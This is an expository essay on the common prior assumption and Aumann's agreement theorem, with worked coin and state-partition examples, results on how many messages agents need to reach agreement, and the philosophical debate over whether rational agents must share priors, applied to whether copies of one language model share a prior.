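# The common prior assumption, and whether AI copies from one base model share priors

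## What is a common prior, and why ask whether AI copies have one?

The common prior assumption, used in game theory and economics, says that all the agents in a model start from the same probabilities, so that when two of them later give different probabilities to a claim, the whole difference comes from what each has learned. Economists have built theories of auctions, insurance and securities trading on it, and they still argue about whether it is reasonable. The assumption has lately become relevant to artificial intelligence because companies run very large numbers of copies of one language model at once, sometimes in teams whose members pass their judgments to one another. Such copies seem more likely than any other agents to share a prior. Whether they do depends on what a prior is, how developers make and run language models, and what "copy" means.

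### One coin, two tosses

A credence is a number from 0 (certain that a claim is false) to 1 (certain that it is true) that measures how firmly someone believes the claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* sets out two rules that most Bayesians accept. First, an agent's credences in a list of possibilities, exactly one of which is true, must not be negative and must add up to 1. Second, when the agent learns something, it should condition on the evidence, which means setting its credence in every possibility the evidence rules out to zero, then multiplying the remaining credences by a common factor so that they add up to 1 again. An agent's credences before it conditions on its own information are its prior, and its credences afterwards are its posterior.

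Suppose Ruth and Tom don't know whether a coin is fair. Its chance of landing heads is some number *f* between 0 and 1, the same on every toss. Both start with a uniform prior, which spreads credence evenly over all values of *f*, so both give heads a probability of 1/2. Then each watches one toss that the other does not see. Ruth's toss lands heads and Tom's lands tails.

A coin with a high *f* was more likely to show Ruth heads, so conditioning on her toss multiplies her density at each value by *f*. Rescaled to a total of 1, her new density is 2*f*. Her probability for heads on the next toss is the average of *f* under that density, the integral of 2*f*² from 0 to 1, which is 2/3. Tom's density becomes 2(1 − *f*), and the same calculation gives him 1/3. In *Laplace's Rule of Succession*, Yudkowsky and Cotton-Barratt prove more generally that after *M* heads and *N* tails, someone who began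 with the uniform prior should give heads on the next toss a probability of (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2).

So Ruth's and Tom's estimates differ by 1/3 although they started out identical, and neither has made a mistake. If they tell each other what they saw, each will know about one head and one tail, and both will arrive at 1/2.

Vera watched the same toss as Ruth but began with a different prior, the Jeffreys prior. Statisticians also use this prior to express ignorance, but it gives more weight to heavily biased coins. Her formula is (*M* + ½)/(*M* + *N* + 1), which yields 3/4 after one head, compared with Ruth's 2/3. Sharing information would not shrink this gap, because they saw the same toss. More tosses would, because both formulas approach the observed frequency of heads in the long run. Ruth and Tom also have different posteriors, but they have a common prior.

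### The assumption and where it came from

The game theorist Robert Aumann gave the standard formal statement in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (1987). A model contains a set of possible states of the world, each of which specifies everything that any agent might be unsure about. Each agent *i* has a prior *p*<sub>i</sub> over the states and an information partition, which groups together states that the agent cannot tell apart. The common prior assumption is that *p*<sub>1</sub> = *p*<sub>2</sub> = … = *p*<sub>n</sub>, so all agents update the same prior.

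The coin example fits this framework if each state records the results of Ruth's toss, Tom's toss and the next toss, which makes eight states. A uniform prior over *f* gives probability 1/4 to three heads, 1/4 to three tails, and 1/12 to each of the six mixed sequences. Ruth's partition has two groups, the four states in which her toss lands heads and the four in which it lands tails. She saw heads, so she is in a group with prior probability 1/2. The states in that group where the next toss also lands heads have total probability 1/4 + 1/12 = 1/3, so her probability of heads on the next toss is 1/3 divided by 1/2, or 2/3. Tom saw tails, and his group also has prior probability 1/2, but its states with heads on the next toss total only 1/12 + 1/12 = 1/6, so the same prior gives him 1/3.

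The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) points out that in a model with finitely many states, one can find a prior for each player individually that yields that player's posteriors. The common prior assumption is therefore restrictive only because it requires all players to share one prior.

The common prior entered game theory to solve a technical problem. Suppose two firms compete on price and neither knows the other's costs. The first firm's best price depends on what it believes about the second firm's costs, on what it thinks the second firm believes about the first firm's costs, and so on through an infinite series of beliefs about beliefs. The economist John Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, proposed replacing this series with an imaginary lottery held before play begins. The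 lottery fixes each firm's "type", meaning its costs, its finances and how much it knows about its rival. Both firms know the odds, which Harsanyi called the "basic probability distribution", but each sees only its own result. Each firm's beliefs about its rival are then conditional probabilities taken from that one distribution, so nobody has to write out the series.

Harsanyi accepted that some real situations might not fit this picture. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by 'Bayesian' Players, Part III* (1968), he called a game consistent if such a basic distribution exists and inconsistent if none does. He advised using a consistent model unless there were special reasons against it, and he showed how to extend the theory to inconsistent games. This advice is much weaker than the claim that rational agents must share a prior. Even so, assuming a common prior became a habit,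 and the assumption is now also called the Harsanyi doctrine. Aumann remarked that an economist who writes "let *p* be the probability" with no subscript for the person has already assumed a common prior.

Hellman and Samet (2012), in *How common are common priors?*, describe the common prior assumption as ubiquitous since Harsanyi and its justification as still in dispute. The dispute is mostly about whether two rational people with the same information can hold different probabilities. Much depends on the assumption, including Aumann's 1976 agreement theorem, under which agents with a common prior cannot have common knowledge that their posteriors for some claim differ. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

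### Making and running a language model

A language model is a large neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Its output depends on billions or more adjustable numbers called weights. Developers create a base model through pretraining, in which they start with random weights, run the network on an enormous body of text, and repeatedly adjust the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

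A base model continues text fluently but is an unreliable assistant, because the most likely continuation of a question may be another question. Developers train it further on sample conversations, on ratings of its answers, or on tasks whose solutions a program can check. This further training is called fine-tuning, and it changes the weights. Many fine-tuned models can come from one base model. Every training run also involves random choices, such as the starting weights in pretraining and the order in which the data arrive. These choices make up the run's seed, and a different seed gives somewhat different weights even with the same data.

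After training, the weights normally stay fixed while people use the model. Each use supplies a context, which is all the text the network processes during that use. It can include the developer's instructions, the user's question, documents, the conversation so far, and notes the software saved from earlier sessions. The network computes a probability for each possible next token, the software picks one at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the context, and the process repeats. This random selection is called sampling, and because of it two runs with the same weights and the same context can produce different answers. The probabilities are for tokens, so it takes further argument to get from them to a credence about a coin or anything else outside the text.

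### Four things "copies" can mean

In ordinary use, an AI "copy" can mean either an instance or a derivative. An instance is one running copy of a model with its own context. A derivative is a model that developers make by further training a base model.

| Kind of copy | Weights | Context | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instances with the same context | Identical | Identical | A program puts one question to one model a hundred times |
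| Instances with different contexts | Identical | Different | A team of agents on one software project, each working on different files |
| Derivatives of one base model | Different, from the same pretrained weights | Same or different | One base model, fine-tuned once for programming and once for medical questions |
| Models trained separately on similar data | Different, from unrelated starting weights | Same or different | Two companies' models, both pretrained on much the same public web pages |

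Real groups of agents mix these cases. A company might run fifty instances of one derivative alongside ten of another, each with its own context. The cases are still worth separating, because the common prior assumption requires every difference of opinion to come from a difference in information, and a different feature of the model has to count as information in each case.

Instances with different contexts resemble Ruth and Tom if the weights supply the prior and the context supplies the information. This division is natural but less clear-cut than in the coin example, because a context can contain an instruction to answer as a pessimist would as well as the report of a toss. The report is evidence about the coin, but it is much less clear that the instruction is evidence about anything.

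With derivatives, what looks like a difference in information may also be a difference in priors. Fine-tuning a base model on medical textbooks gives it information in one sense, so two derivatives trained on different books might be like Ruth and Tom. But the information ends up in the weights, and the same training may also change how the model responds to later evidence, which would make the derivatives more like Ruth and Vera. Models with separate pretraining have no common ancestor, so they are copies only in a loose sense. If they share a prior, it must come from similar data and training methods.

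Model instances with the same context seem to share the same prior and the same information. Their stated probabilities can still differ, because sampling may lead one instance to write 60% and another 70%. We then have to decide whether the instances disagree or whether sampling only adds noise to how they express the same underlying credence.

### When several views have to guide one agent

Suppose a larger system has to act on the probabilities reported by several copies, which are then its subagents. It could average their numbers, but that loses the information that they differed. It could instead keep them all in a credal set, a set of probability distributions that represents a state of belief too indefinite for one number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) likens this set to a "credal committee", in which each distribution is one member's opinion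 and every member conditions separately on new evidence. Stewart and Ojea Quintana's *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling with Imprecise Probabilities* develops a version in which the set contains the members' distributions and all weighted averages of them. If the members agree completely, the result is a single distribution. If they differ, the result is a range, which this report calls aggregation imprecision.

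A system with Ruth and Tom as its subagents would have a range from 1/3 to 2/3 for heads. If it were offered a ticket for fifty cents that pays a dollar on heads, Ruth, at 2/3, would favour buying and Tom, at 1/3, would favour declining. The system would have no single probability to decide with. If it waited while both watched ten more tosses, and five came up heads, their probabilities would become 7/13 and 6/13, and the range would be 1/13 wide. If it let them talk instead, the range would vanish at once.

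The range measures how far the subagents differ, so a narrow range does not mean that they have used their evidence well. If Ruth and Tom had each seen heads, both would say 2/3 and the range would have zero width, but the two tosses together support 3/4.

If Ruth and Vera were the subagents, talking would not narrow the range of their probabilities, which would stay at 2/3 to 3/4 until new tosses came in. This is the practical reason to ask whether copies of a model share a prior. If a designer's copies give a claim probabilities from 0.3 to 0.6, the designer can try to close the gap by letting each copy process what the others have in their contexts. If the copies share a prior and condition properly on this information, they will arrive at the same probability. If their priors differ, they may well still disagree, and the system must then either act without a single probability or get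 one by a rule, such as averaging, that does not come from the evidence.

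## What does Aumann's agreement theorem prove, and what does it leave out?

People with the same prior can still disagree, as Ruth and Tom do at 2/3 and 1/3. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved that two people with the same prior must have equal posteriors for an event once those posteriors are common knowledge, however different their evidence. He published the result "with some diffidence" because the mathematics is trivial given the right framework, which is mostly a precise definition of common knowledge.

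### Common knowledge as a region of states

Aumann's model has a set of states, a common prior *p*, and an information partition for each of two agents, Alice and Bob. Alice's cell is the group in her partition that contains the true state, and she knows an event if it contains every state in that cell. She knows that Bob knows the event if it also contains every cell of Bob's that overlaps hers, because for all she knows, Bob's cell could be any of these. For Alice to know that Bob knows that Alice knows the event, it must also contain every cell of Alice's that overlaps those cells of Bob's.

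The region grows in this way until a further step adds nothing. It is then one cell of the meet, the finest partition that is coarser than both agents' partitions. An event is common knowledge exactly when it includes the whole cell of the meet that contains the true state. Collins, in *How We Can Agree to Disagree*, pictures the states as a field with red fences around one agent's cells and blue fences around the other's. A walker can climb any single fence but must stop where a red and a blue fence run together. The cell of the meet is all the ground the walker can reach.

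Let *M* be that cell and *A* the event the agents care about, and suppose it is common knowledge that Alice's posterior for *A* is *q*<sub>1</sub> and Bob's is *q*<sub>2</sub>. The proof has four steps.

1. The meet is coarser than Alice's partition, so *M* consists of whole cells of hers, *P*<sub>1</sub>, *P*<sub>2</sub> and so on, which do not overlap.
2. Her posterior is common knowledge, so it is *q*<sub>1</sub> at every state in *M*. In each of those cells, therefore, *p*(*A* ∩ *P*<sub>j</sub>) = *q*<sub>1</sub> *p*(*P*<sub>j</sub>).
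3. Adding these equations over all the cells gives *p*(*A* ∩ *M*) = *q*<sub>1</sub> *p*(*M*). So *q*<sub>1</sub> is the prior's conditional probability of *A* on *M*.
4. The same steps with Bob's cells show that *q*<sub>2</sub> is also the prior's conditional probability of *A* on *M*. There is only one prior, so *q*<sub>1</sub> = *q*<sub>2</sub>.

The proof first uses the common prior in step 4. If Alice and Bob had different priors, each person's posterior would still equal their own conditional probability given *M*, but the two probabilities could differ, as Ruth's and Vera's do, by an amount that depends on how far apart the priors are.

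Steps 2 and 3 use only the fact that a quantity with the same value on each of several separate cells has that value on their union. Collins notes that this is true of expected values too, so the theorem also covers two investors' estimates of a share's value.

### Each knows the other's number, and they still differ

Common knowledge is much stronger than each agent knowing the other's posterior. Aumann showed this with an example that has four equally likely states, α, β, γ and δ. Alice can tell whether the state is in {α, β} or {γ, δ}. Bob can tell whether it is in {α, β, γ} or is δ. The event *A* is {α, δ}, and the true state is α.

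| State | Is *A* true? | Alice's posterior | Bob's posterior | Alice's posterior after Bob announces 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α (true state) | Yes | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| β | No | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| γ | No | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0 |
| δ | Yes | 1/2 | 1 | Bob would not have announced 1/3 |

Alice thinks the state is α or β. Bob's posterior is 1/3 in both, so she knows his posterior. Bob thinks the state is α, β or γ. Alice's posterior is 1/2 in all three, so he knows hers. Both therefore know that their posteriors differ. But Bob cannot exclude γ, and in γ Alice could not exclude δ, where Bob's posterior is 1. So Bob does not know that Alice knows his posterior. The only cell of the meet of their partitions is the whole set of four states, and Bob's posterior varies across it, so his posterior is not common knowledge. Alice's posterior is 1/2 in every state, so it is common knowledge and, as the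 proof requires, equals the prior probability of *A* on the whole set.

Suppose Alice and Bob take turns announcing their posteriors. Alice says 1/2, and Bob learns nothing, because she would have said 1/2 in any state. Bob says 1/3, which makes it public that the state is not δ. Alice says 1/2 again, and this time Bob learns that the state is not γ, because if it were, she would now know that and say 0. He is left with α and β, so he changes his posterior to 1/2.

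A bet can reveal information in the same way. Suppose Bob offers to sell Alice, for 40 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if *A* is true. The ticket is worth 33 cents to him and 50 to her, so both seem to gain. But Alice would accept only in α or β, so if she accepts, Bob learns that the ticket is worth 50 cents and regrets the offer. In *Agreeing to agree*, Lehrer and Samet (2011) describe a general pattern in which each party's willingness to bet refines the other's information, until their posteriors coincide and one of them refuses.

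### How a conversation reaches agreement

The 1976 theorem applies to agents who already have common knowledge of their posteriors. Aumann also suggested that agents could reach common knowledge by exchanging posteriors, and he gave a coin example in which one exchange may not be enough. Suppose Ruth gets three heads in four tosses, Tom gets one head in four, and neither knows how many times the other tossed. They announce 2/3 and 1/3, the same numbers they would have announced if each had tossed once and Ruth had got heads and Tom tails. Ruth cannot tell how much evidence Tom's 1/3 is based on, so she has to weigh the possibilities, announce a new number, and hear Tom's next one.

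Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, proved that if both information partitions are finite, this exchange of posteriors always ends in agreement. Each announcement either splits some cell of the listener's partition or gives the listener nothing new. Bayesian agents never forget, so split cells never rejoin, and a finite partition can split only a finite number of times. If a full round splits nothing, each agent already knew what the other would say in every state still possible. The posteriors are then common knowledge, so by Aumann's theorem they are equal.

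The announcements that lead to agreement can follow very odd patterns. For any number *n*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis built a case in which both agents repeat the same conflicting posteriors for *n* − 1 steps and then agree at the next one. Four decades later, their paper *Rational Dialogues* (2023) showed that almost any finite list of announced probabilities could open a conversation between two perfect Bayesians with a common prior. The only exceptions are lists in which one agent announces 0 or 1 and the other does not immediately agree. In one of the paper's examples, the agents say 1/4 four times in a row, apparently in full agreement, and then both say 3/4.

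The construction works backwards from the end of the conversation. It starts with a model that already produces every announcement except the first. To make the first announcement 1/4, for example, it adds two states to each of the first speaker's cells, one where *A* is true and one where it is false, weighted so that the probability of *A* in every cell is 1/4. The first speaker then announces 1/4 whatever they have seen, so the listener learns nothing from it. The listener can recognise the extra states and would announce 0 or 1 in them. When the listener announces a probability strictly between 0 and 1, both agents can rule out the extra states, and the original conversation proceeds.

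A transcript alone can therefore hardly ever prove that two agents lack a common prior. If two copies of a model repeat 0.3 and 0.6 to each other for ten rounds, a designer can't conclude that their priors differ without knowing what each copy might have seen.

Over many conversations, though, a shared prior should produce a statistical pattern. In an example from the computer scientist Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement*, Bob gives a 5% chance that useful quantum computers will arrive by 2050, and Alice has just told him that she gives it 90%. If they share a prior and she knows that he updates on it correctly, she should expect his next estimate to be 90% on average, because her 90% already averages over everything Bob might know. In a later talk, *Common Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement Theorem*, Aaronson (2015) concluded that rational disagreements should follow unbiased random walks,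 so that neither side can predict who will be more sceptical next time. Human arguments almost never follow this pattern.

### How many messages it takes

Aaronson's 2005 paper on the complexity of agreement gives an upper bound on how many messages two agents with a common prior need to approximately agree. Suppose they take turns announcing their expectation of some quantity between 0 and 1, such as the probability of an event. After at most 1/(δε²) messages, they will agree to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ. They need at most 64 messages to agree within 1/4 with probability 3/4, and at most 1,000 to agree within 0.1 with probability 0.9. The bound doesn't depend on the number of possible states, so it is the same however much the agents know. Aaronson had set out to prove the opposite, because he suspected that honest people disagree when reaching agreement would take too long.

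Aaronson's proof tracks the average, over the prior, of the square of an agent's estimate. Suppose Alice announces her estimate and Bob updates. Bob now knows her estimate as well as his own information, so over all the states where she says 0.7, his new estimates average 0.7. His estimate is hers plus a difference that averages zero for each value she announces, so the average square rises by exactly the average squared difference. If the two estimates differ by more than ε with probability more than δ, the rise is more than δε². The average square can never exceed 1, so this can happen at most 1/(δε²) times. In the four-state example, the average square is 1/4 for Alice's estimates, 1/3 for Bob's, and 3/8 for Alice's after she hears Bob. It then stops rising because they agree.

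Agents don't have to announce exact numbers. In Aaronson's version, each agent says only "high", "low" or "medium", relative to what an outsider who knew the prior and had heard the conversation would expect. The number of messages is still of order 1/(δε²), although the constant in his proof is 3,072. If *N* agents pass messages along a network in which any agent can reach any other in at most *d* steps, the order is *Nd*²/(δε²). He also built cases where agents who repeatedly announce their estimates need almost 1/ε² messages, while two deliberately noisy messages would be enough.

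The result has two limits. The probability of agreement, 1 − δ, is calculated from the shared prior, so strictly the result shows that each agent expects to agree. If that prior is mistaken, the states that actually occur may mostly be ones the agents think very unlikely, and the bound does not apply there. The bound also covers only the number of messages, not the work of computing them. Aaronson gave a procedure with which agents with limited computing power could imitate the ideal conversation undetectably, but its running time is exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶), and he called it impractical.

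### Agreement can leave the answer unknown

Suppose someone tosses two fair coins and shows one to Alice and the other to Bob. Whatever Alice sees, Bob's coin is equally likely to match it or not, so her posterior probability that the coins match is 1/2, and so is his. Because both posteriors are 1/2 in every state, they are common knowledge. Alice and Bob therefore agree before either speaks, and they could announce 1/2 to each other forever without learning anything. Yet their combined information determines the answer, and if Alice said "mine is heads," Bob would know whether the coins match.

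The probability two people agree on need not be 1/2. Lehrer and Samet describe two firms, each of which knows only whether it is itself profitable, and ask how likely it is that both are in the same position. If the prior gives 0.4 to both being profitable, 0.4 to both losing money, and 0.1 to each mixed case, then each firm is 80% confident that they are alike, whether or not it is profitable. One time in five they differ, but both firms stay 80% confident that they are alike however many times they exchange percentages.

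Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved in 1982 that such cases are rare, in the sense that a randomly chosen prior produces one with probability zero. Suppose the two coins are slightly biased, so that two heads have probability 0.26, two tails 0.24, and each mixed result 0.25. Alice's posterior for a match is now about 0.51 if she sees heads and 0.49 if she sees tails. Bob can infer her coin from her posterior, and then he knows whether the coins match. But this works only if she reports her posterior exactly. Agents who round to the nearest ten per cent both say 50%, as before. For agents that round their reports, or add noise when they put a credence into words, cases where different observations lead to nearly equal posteriors also matter, and these are not rare.

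Agreement does bring accuracy under a condition that *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) calls "rectangle substitutes". Roughly, each agent's information must be worth less to someone who already has the other's. Two forecasters who read overlapping news reports come close to this, while the two coins are the opposite case, because each is worthless alone and decisive with the other. When the condition holds, agents who run Aaronson's three-word protocol to a fine enough tolerance also end up close to the estimate their pooled information supports, and once they agree they keep agreeing. To reach accuracy ε, the result uses a tolerance of ε³/1000, so the agents have to agree far more closely than the accuracy they want.

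What the agents announce also matters. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, analyse a chain of fair bits, each +1 or −1. In a three-bit case, Alice sees the first and third bits and Bob sees the second. The probability that the right action is "yes" is 0.5 + 0.20*b*<sub>1</sub> + 0.15*b*<sub>1</sub>*b*<sub>2</sub> + 0.10*b*<sub>1</sub>*b*<sub>2</sub>*b*<sub>3</sub>. If they exchange probabilities, Alice opens with 0.7 or 0.3, from which Bob learns *b*<sub>1</sub>. His reply reveals *b*<sub>2</sub>, and Alice can then compute the exact probability. If they exchange only the action each favours, Alice says "yes" whenever *b*<sub>1</sub> is +1 and "no" otherwise. Bob's bit is never enough to make him favour the other action, so he says the same, and every later message repeats the first. They always agree, but a quarter of the time they agree on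 the action that is less likely to be right given all three bits. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) shows more generally that when agents talk until they agree on the best action for a third party to take, the share of the achievable reward they secure can shrink exponentially as the number of bits needed to solve the problem grows.

### Sharing a prior and knowing which prior it is

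People who respect each other's judgment still go on disagreeing, and many writers have taken this as evidence that they have different priors. Aumann raised this possibility in 1976 but thought the evidence inconclusive, because even people who respect each other's judgment may suspect each other of systematic errors in calculating their posteriors.

In *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, the philosopher Lederman argues that the informal motivations for Aumann's assumptions support them at most at the actual state, whereas Aumann's model makes them common knowledge. The usual reason for assuming a common prior is that rational people with the same evidence should have the same beliefs. If that is right, rational agents share a prior, but it doesn't follow that they have common knowledge of which prior they share. Aumann's model adds this by using the same prior *p* at every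 state. It also makes it common knowledge that the agents update by conditioning, know what they know, and update only on truths. Lederman constructs cases where all these assumptions hold at the actual state and the agents still agree to disagree.

In the simplest case there are six states, and two agents, Evens and Odds, each estimate the probability that the true state's number is even. Evens learns which of the pairs {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5, 6} contains the true state, and has a uniform prior in every state. Odds learns whether the true state is in {1, 2, 3} or {4, 5, 6}. Odds has the same uniform prior in the first three states, but in the last three has a prior that gives 4/9 to state 5 and 1/9 to each of the others. Evens's posterior is 1/2 in every state. Odds's posterior is 1/3 in the first three states and (1/9 + 1/9)/(6/9), which is also 1/3, in the last three. Both posteriors are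 therefore common knowledge, and they differ. If the true state is 1, they differ even though the two agents have the same prior there and have both updated on it correctly.

The disagreement persists only because it is not common knowledge that Odds and Evens share a prior. In state 1, each knows that they do. But Odds thinks the state might be 3, in which case Evens would think it might be 4, where their priors differ. If a trustworthy outsider publicly announced that the priors were the same, only states 1, 2 and 3 would remain possible. Evens would then say 1/2, which she would not say in state 3, so Odds would rule out state 3 and move to 1/2 as well.

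That remedy fails in Lederman's second case. Two agents, Leo and Ulrich, have common knowledge that they share a prior, but they still assign different probabilities, 2/3 and 1/2, because it is not common knowledge which prior they share. One could object that ideally rational agents would know which prior is the rational one. Lederman replies that the rational prior might depend on physical facts nobody knows, and that even if pure reasoning could reveal it, a rational person can be unsure of things that pure reasoning could settle, such as an unproved conjecture about prime numbers.

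The weakness of these examples is that they depend on exact probabilities. Odds's second prior has exactly the weights that make his answer 1/3 in both halves. If it gave state 5 a probability of 0.40 and the others 0.12 each, he would say 0.375 in the second half. Saying 1/3 would then reveal which prior he had, and the conversation would end in agreement at 1/2. Lederman concedes that the finite examples feel artificial, and suggests that in realistic ones an agent is unsure over a whole interval of possible priors. That seems right, and a single announced number would then fit many combinations of prior and evidence, but he does not work out such a case. His argument does show that public disagreement does not prove that people have different priors, but how much actual disagreement it explains remains open.

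Instances of one language model are unusual because a developer can tell all of them that they have identical weights. If the weights supply a prior, the instances could then have common knowledge that they share it. Like Leo and Ulrich, they would have a common prior that they might not be able to describe.

The assumption that agents update only on truths can fail in a more familiar way, when an agent is certain of something false. Collins considers three equally likely states, *u*, *v* and *w*. One agent knows only that the state is one of the three. The other is certain in all three states that it is *u* or *v*, and so is mistaken if it is *w*. The first agent gives *w* probability 1/3 and the second gives it 0, even though each is certain of the other's probability, certain that the other is certain, and so on. The theorem still holds if each agent's prior gives zero probability to the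 states where that agent would be mistaken. Collins doubts that agents can meet this condition and also share a prior, because Alice may well give some probability to Bob's being wrong about something, while Bob's own prior must give it none.

### Agreement without a prior

Recent work in computer science drops the Bayesian framework and requires only that each party's predictions be calibrated, so that, for example, events they give a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) studies a model and a human, such as a diagnostic program and a doctor, who have different information about each day's case. They take turns stating predictions until they are within ε of each other, and then both learn the outcome.

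Each party must satisfy "conversation calibration". Among all conversations in which the doctor says 0.4 and the program replies 0.6 at a given round, the event must happen 60% of the time. For every other pair of numbers, the event's frequency must likewise match the reply. The condition ignores everything said earlier in the conversation, which makes it much weaker than Bayesian updating. Collina and colleagues give an efficient procedure that makes any existing predictor satisfy it, at least approximately, without requiring either party to have a prior.

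If both parties meet the condition, then over a long enough run they agree within ε after at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds on all but a fraction δ of days. Aaronson proved the same bound with a similar argument. Suppose the doctor predicts 0.4 and the program replies with 0.6. If the outcomes on those days average 0.6, the program's average squared error is lower than the doctor's by 0.2², or 0.04. Every reply that differs by more than ε lowers the error by more than ε², so a longer disagreement leaves both parties more accurate. The error cannot fall below zero, which limits the number of such replies. The result also holds for a group if one member is calibrated with each of the others and each of them is calibrated with that member.

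Bayesians who share a correct prior automatically satisfy conversation calibration, and Collina and colleagues use this to recover Aaronson's theorem for a single conversation. Agents can also satisfy it without sharing a prior, so quick agreement does not show that they share one. Calibration does not solve the two-coin problem either, since the coins match half the time and agents who keep giving a 50% chance of a match are therefore perfectly calibrated. Language models cannot be assumed to be calibrated. Shi and colleagues found that the probabilities models stated in words were often no more useful to a partner than bare recommendations until the probabilities were adjusted with a correction fitted to past outcomes.

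Calibration is a property of a long series of predictions, and the parties must learn the outcomes as they go. A hospital with thousands of similar cases can check whether the outcomes it gave a 60% chance happened about 60% of the time. For a question that comes up once, such as whether a particular treaty will hold, there is no series to check, and the probabilities two agents give still depend on their priors.

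## Must rational agents with the same information have the same probabilities?

Aumann's theorem assumes a common prior. Someone who thinks reasonable people can start from different probabilities may accept the proof and still doubt that the theorem applies to anybody. The assumption needs a separate argument, and Harsanyi and Aumann both tried to give one.

### The case for a common prior

Harsanyi defended the assumption as a principle, as Aumann reported in 1976. According to Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, Harsanyi thought that rational agents would share a prior because reason picks out one correct probability for each situation. He proposed criteria for finding it, including simplicity and the principle of indifference, which gives equal probabilities to possibilities that the evidence does not distinguish.

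Even for the coin, indifference doesn't determine a single prior, because the result depends on which quantity one is indifferent about. Spreading credence evenly over the coin's chance of heads, *f*, gives Ruth's uniform prior. But *f* is also the squared sine of some angle between 0 and 90 degrees, and spreading credence evenly over that angle gives Vera's Jeffreys prior.

Aumann's own defence of the common prior assumption, in his 1987 paper on correlated equilibrium, starts by asking why economists let utilities differ from person to person but not probabilities. The question arises because the statistician Leonard Savage had shown in 1954 that anyone whose choices satisfy certain axioms acts as if maximising expected utility, with a utility function and a probability distribution that both come from that person's own preferences.

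Aumann answered that it makes sense to look for unbiased probabilities but not unbiased utilities, because utilities express tastes. We criticise people for wishful thinking when they let their hopes affect their estimates, and we ask experts how likely something is, but it would be silly to ask them what to like. He concluded that people who have "always been fed precisely the same information" have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities.

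The contrast with tastes shows that some probabilities are better than others, but not that one is best. Two doctors could read the same file and put a patient's chance of recovery at 70% and 75% without either engaging in wishful thinking. Aumann could fairly reply that the doctors trained in different hospitals and saw different patients, so they have not *always* had the same information. But then hardly any two people meet his condition, so everyday disagreements can neither confirm nor refute his claim.

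### A game that both players expect to win

Aumann also argued, on practical grounds, that models without a common prior predict very little. In his 1987 paper, players have probabilities for everything, including one another's choices. A mediator could pick a combination of actions at random, using known odds, and privately tell each player only that player's part. The odds form a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by ignoring the mediator while the others obey. Aumann proved that players who have a common prior and maximise their expected payoff in every state will act as if such a mediator were guiding them.

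If each player has different odds in mind, all that remains is a "subjective" correlated equilibrium, in which each player's action is best by that player's own odds. To show how little this rules out, Aumann used a game in which whatever one player wins, the other loses. These are the payoffs to the player who chooses the row:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Middle | −2 | 9 | −9 |
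| Bottom | −2 | −9 | 9 |

The row player can guarantee a payoff of at least 1 by choosing top, and the column player can guarantee losing no more than 1 by choosing left. Game theorists since von Neumann and Morgenstern have regarded top and left as the rational choices in this game.

Now suppose that the row player gives probability 1/3 to middle and centre, 1/3 to bottom and right, and 1/6 to each of the mismatches (middle and right, bottom and centre). The column player gives 1/3 to each mismatch and 1/6 to each match. When the row player is about to choose middle, she thinks the column player will choose centre with probability 2/3. She expects 9 × 2/3 − 9 × 1/3 = 3, which is more than the 2 she expects from top. When the column player is about to choose centre, he thinks she will choose bottom with probability 2/3, so he also expects 3, against 2 from left. Each player makes the best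 choice given their own probabilities, and nobody plays top or left. Both expect to gain 3, even though their payoffs always add up to zero.

A common prior makes this impossible, because expected payoffs calculated from one distribution must also add up to zero. The game is not unusual. Aumann noted that any two-player game in which no action is weakly dominated (never better than some alternative and sometimes worse) has a subjective correlated equilibrium in which each player expects almost the highest payoff in the table.

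This is a good reason for an economist to want a common prior, but it isn't evidence that the players have one. It does show that certain differences in priors couldn't last. If the two played a thousand rounds, their winnings would still add up to zero, so at least one of them would average far less than 3 and have reason to reconsider.

### Probabilities as personal as tastes

Savage's axioms apply to each person separately. If Ruth would rather win a dollar on rain than a dollar on no rain, the axioms commit her to thinking rain more likely, and to many other preferences consistent with this one. They don't constrain how her preferences relate to another person's. Savage wrote that his view allows two reasonable people to have different confidence in a claim on the same evidence. *A Note on Bayesian Rationality and Correlated Equilibrium* (2015) cites this remark against the common prior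 assumption. Aumann thought that Savage might still have welcomed the assumption as a further axiom, under which cautious agents with the same information, and common knowledge that all are rational, never bet against each other. He admitted that this was speculation, since Savage had died.

The economist Stephen Morris considered Aumann's puzzle and reached the opposite conclusion. In *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory* (1995), he asks why economists have accepted personal utilities but not personal probabilities. According to the summary in *A Note on Bayesian Rationality and Correlated Equilibrium*, he objects that it makes little sense to give individuals their own beliefs and then stipulate that those beliefs are all the same.

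In another 1995 paper, *Speculative Investor Behavior and Learning*, Morris tests the claim on a concrete case. Investors are about to trade shares in a company that has never paid a dividend. They know that it has a fixed but unknown chance of paying one each year. One investor adopts the uniform prior and another the Jeffreys prior, as Ruth and Vera did with the coin. Morris could think of no criterion, "rational or otherwise", that would force them to use the same prior.

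Morris thinks it would make sense for each investor to treat the other's prior as a clue to information they lack only if new companies' prospects were drawn from some stable distribution that one investor knew more about. If the company is really new, there is no such distribution.

He has a similar answer to the argument that experience makes people's probabilities converge. Aumann recalled that Savage often pointed out that all "reasonable" priors eventually lead to similar conclusions, as Ruth's and Vera's do. But this supports a common prior only about processes that people have observed for a long time, and new kinds of event keep occurring.

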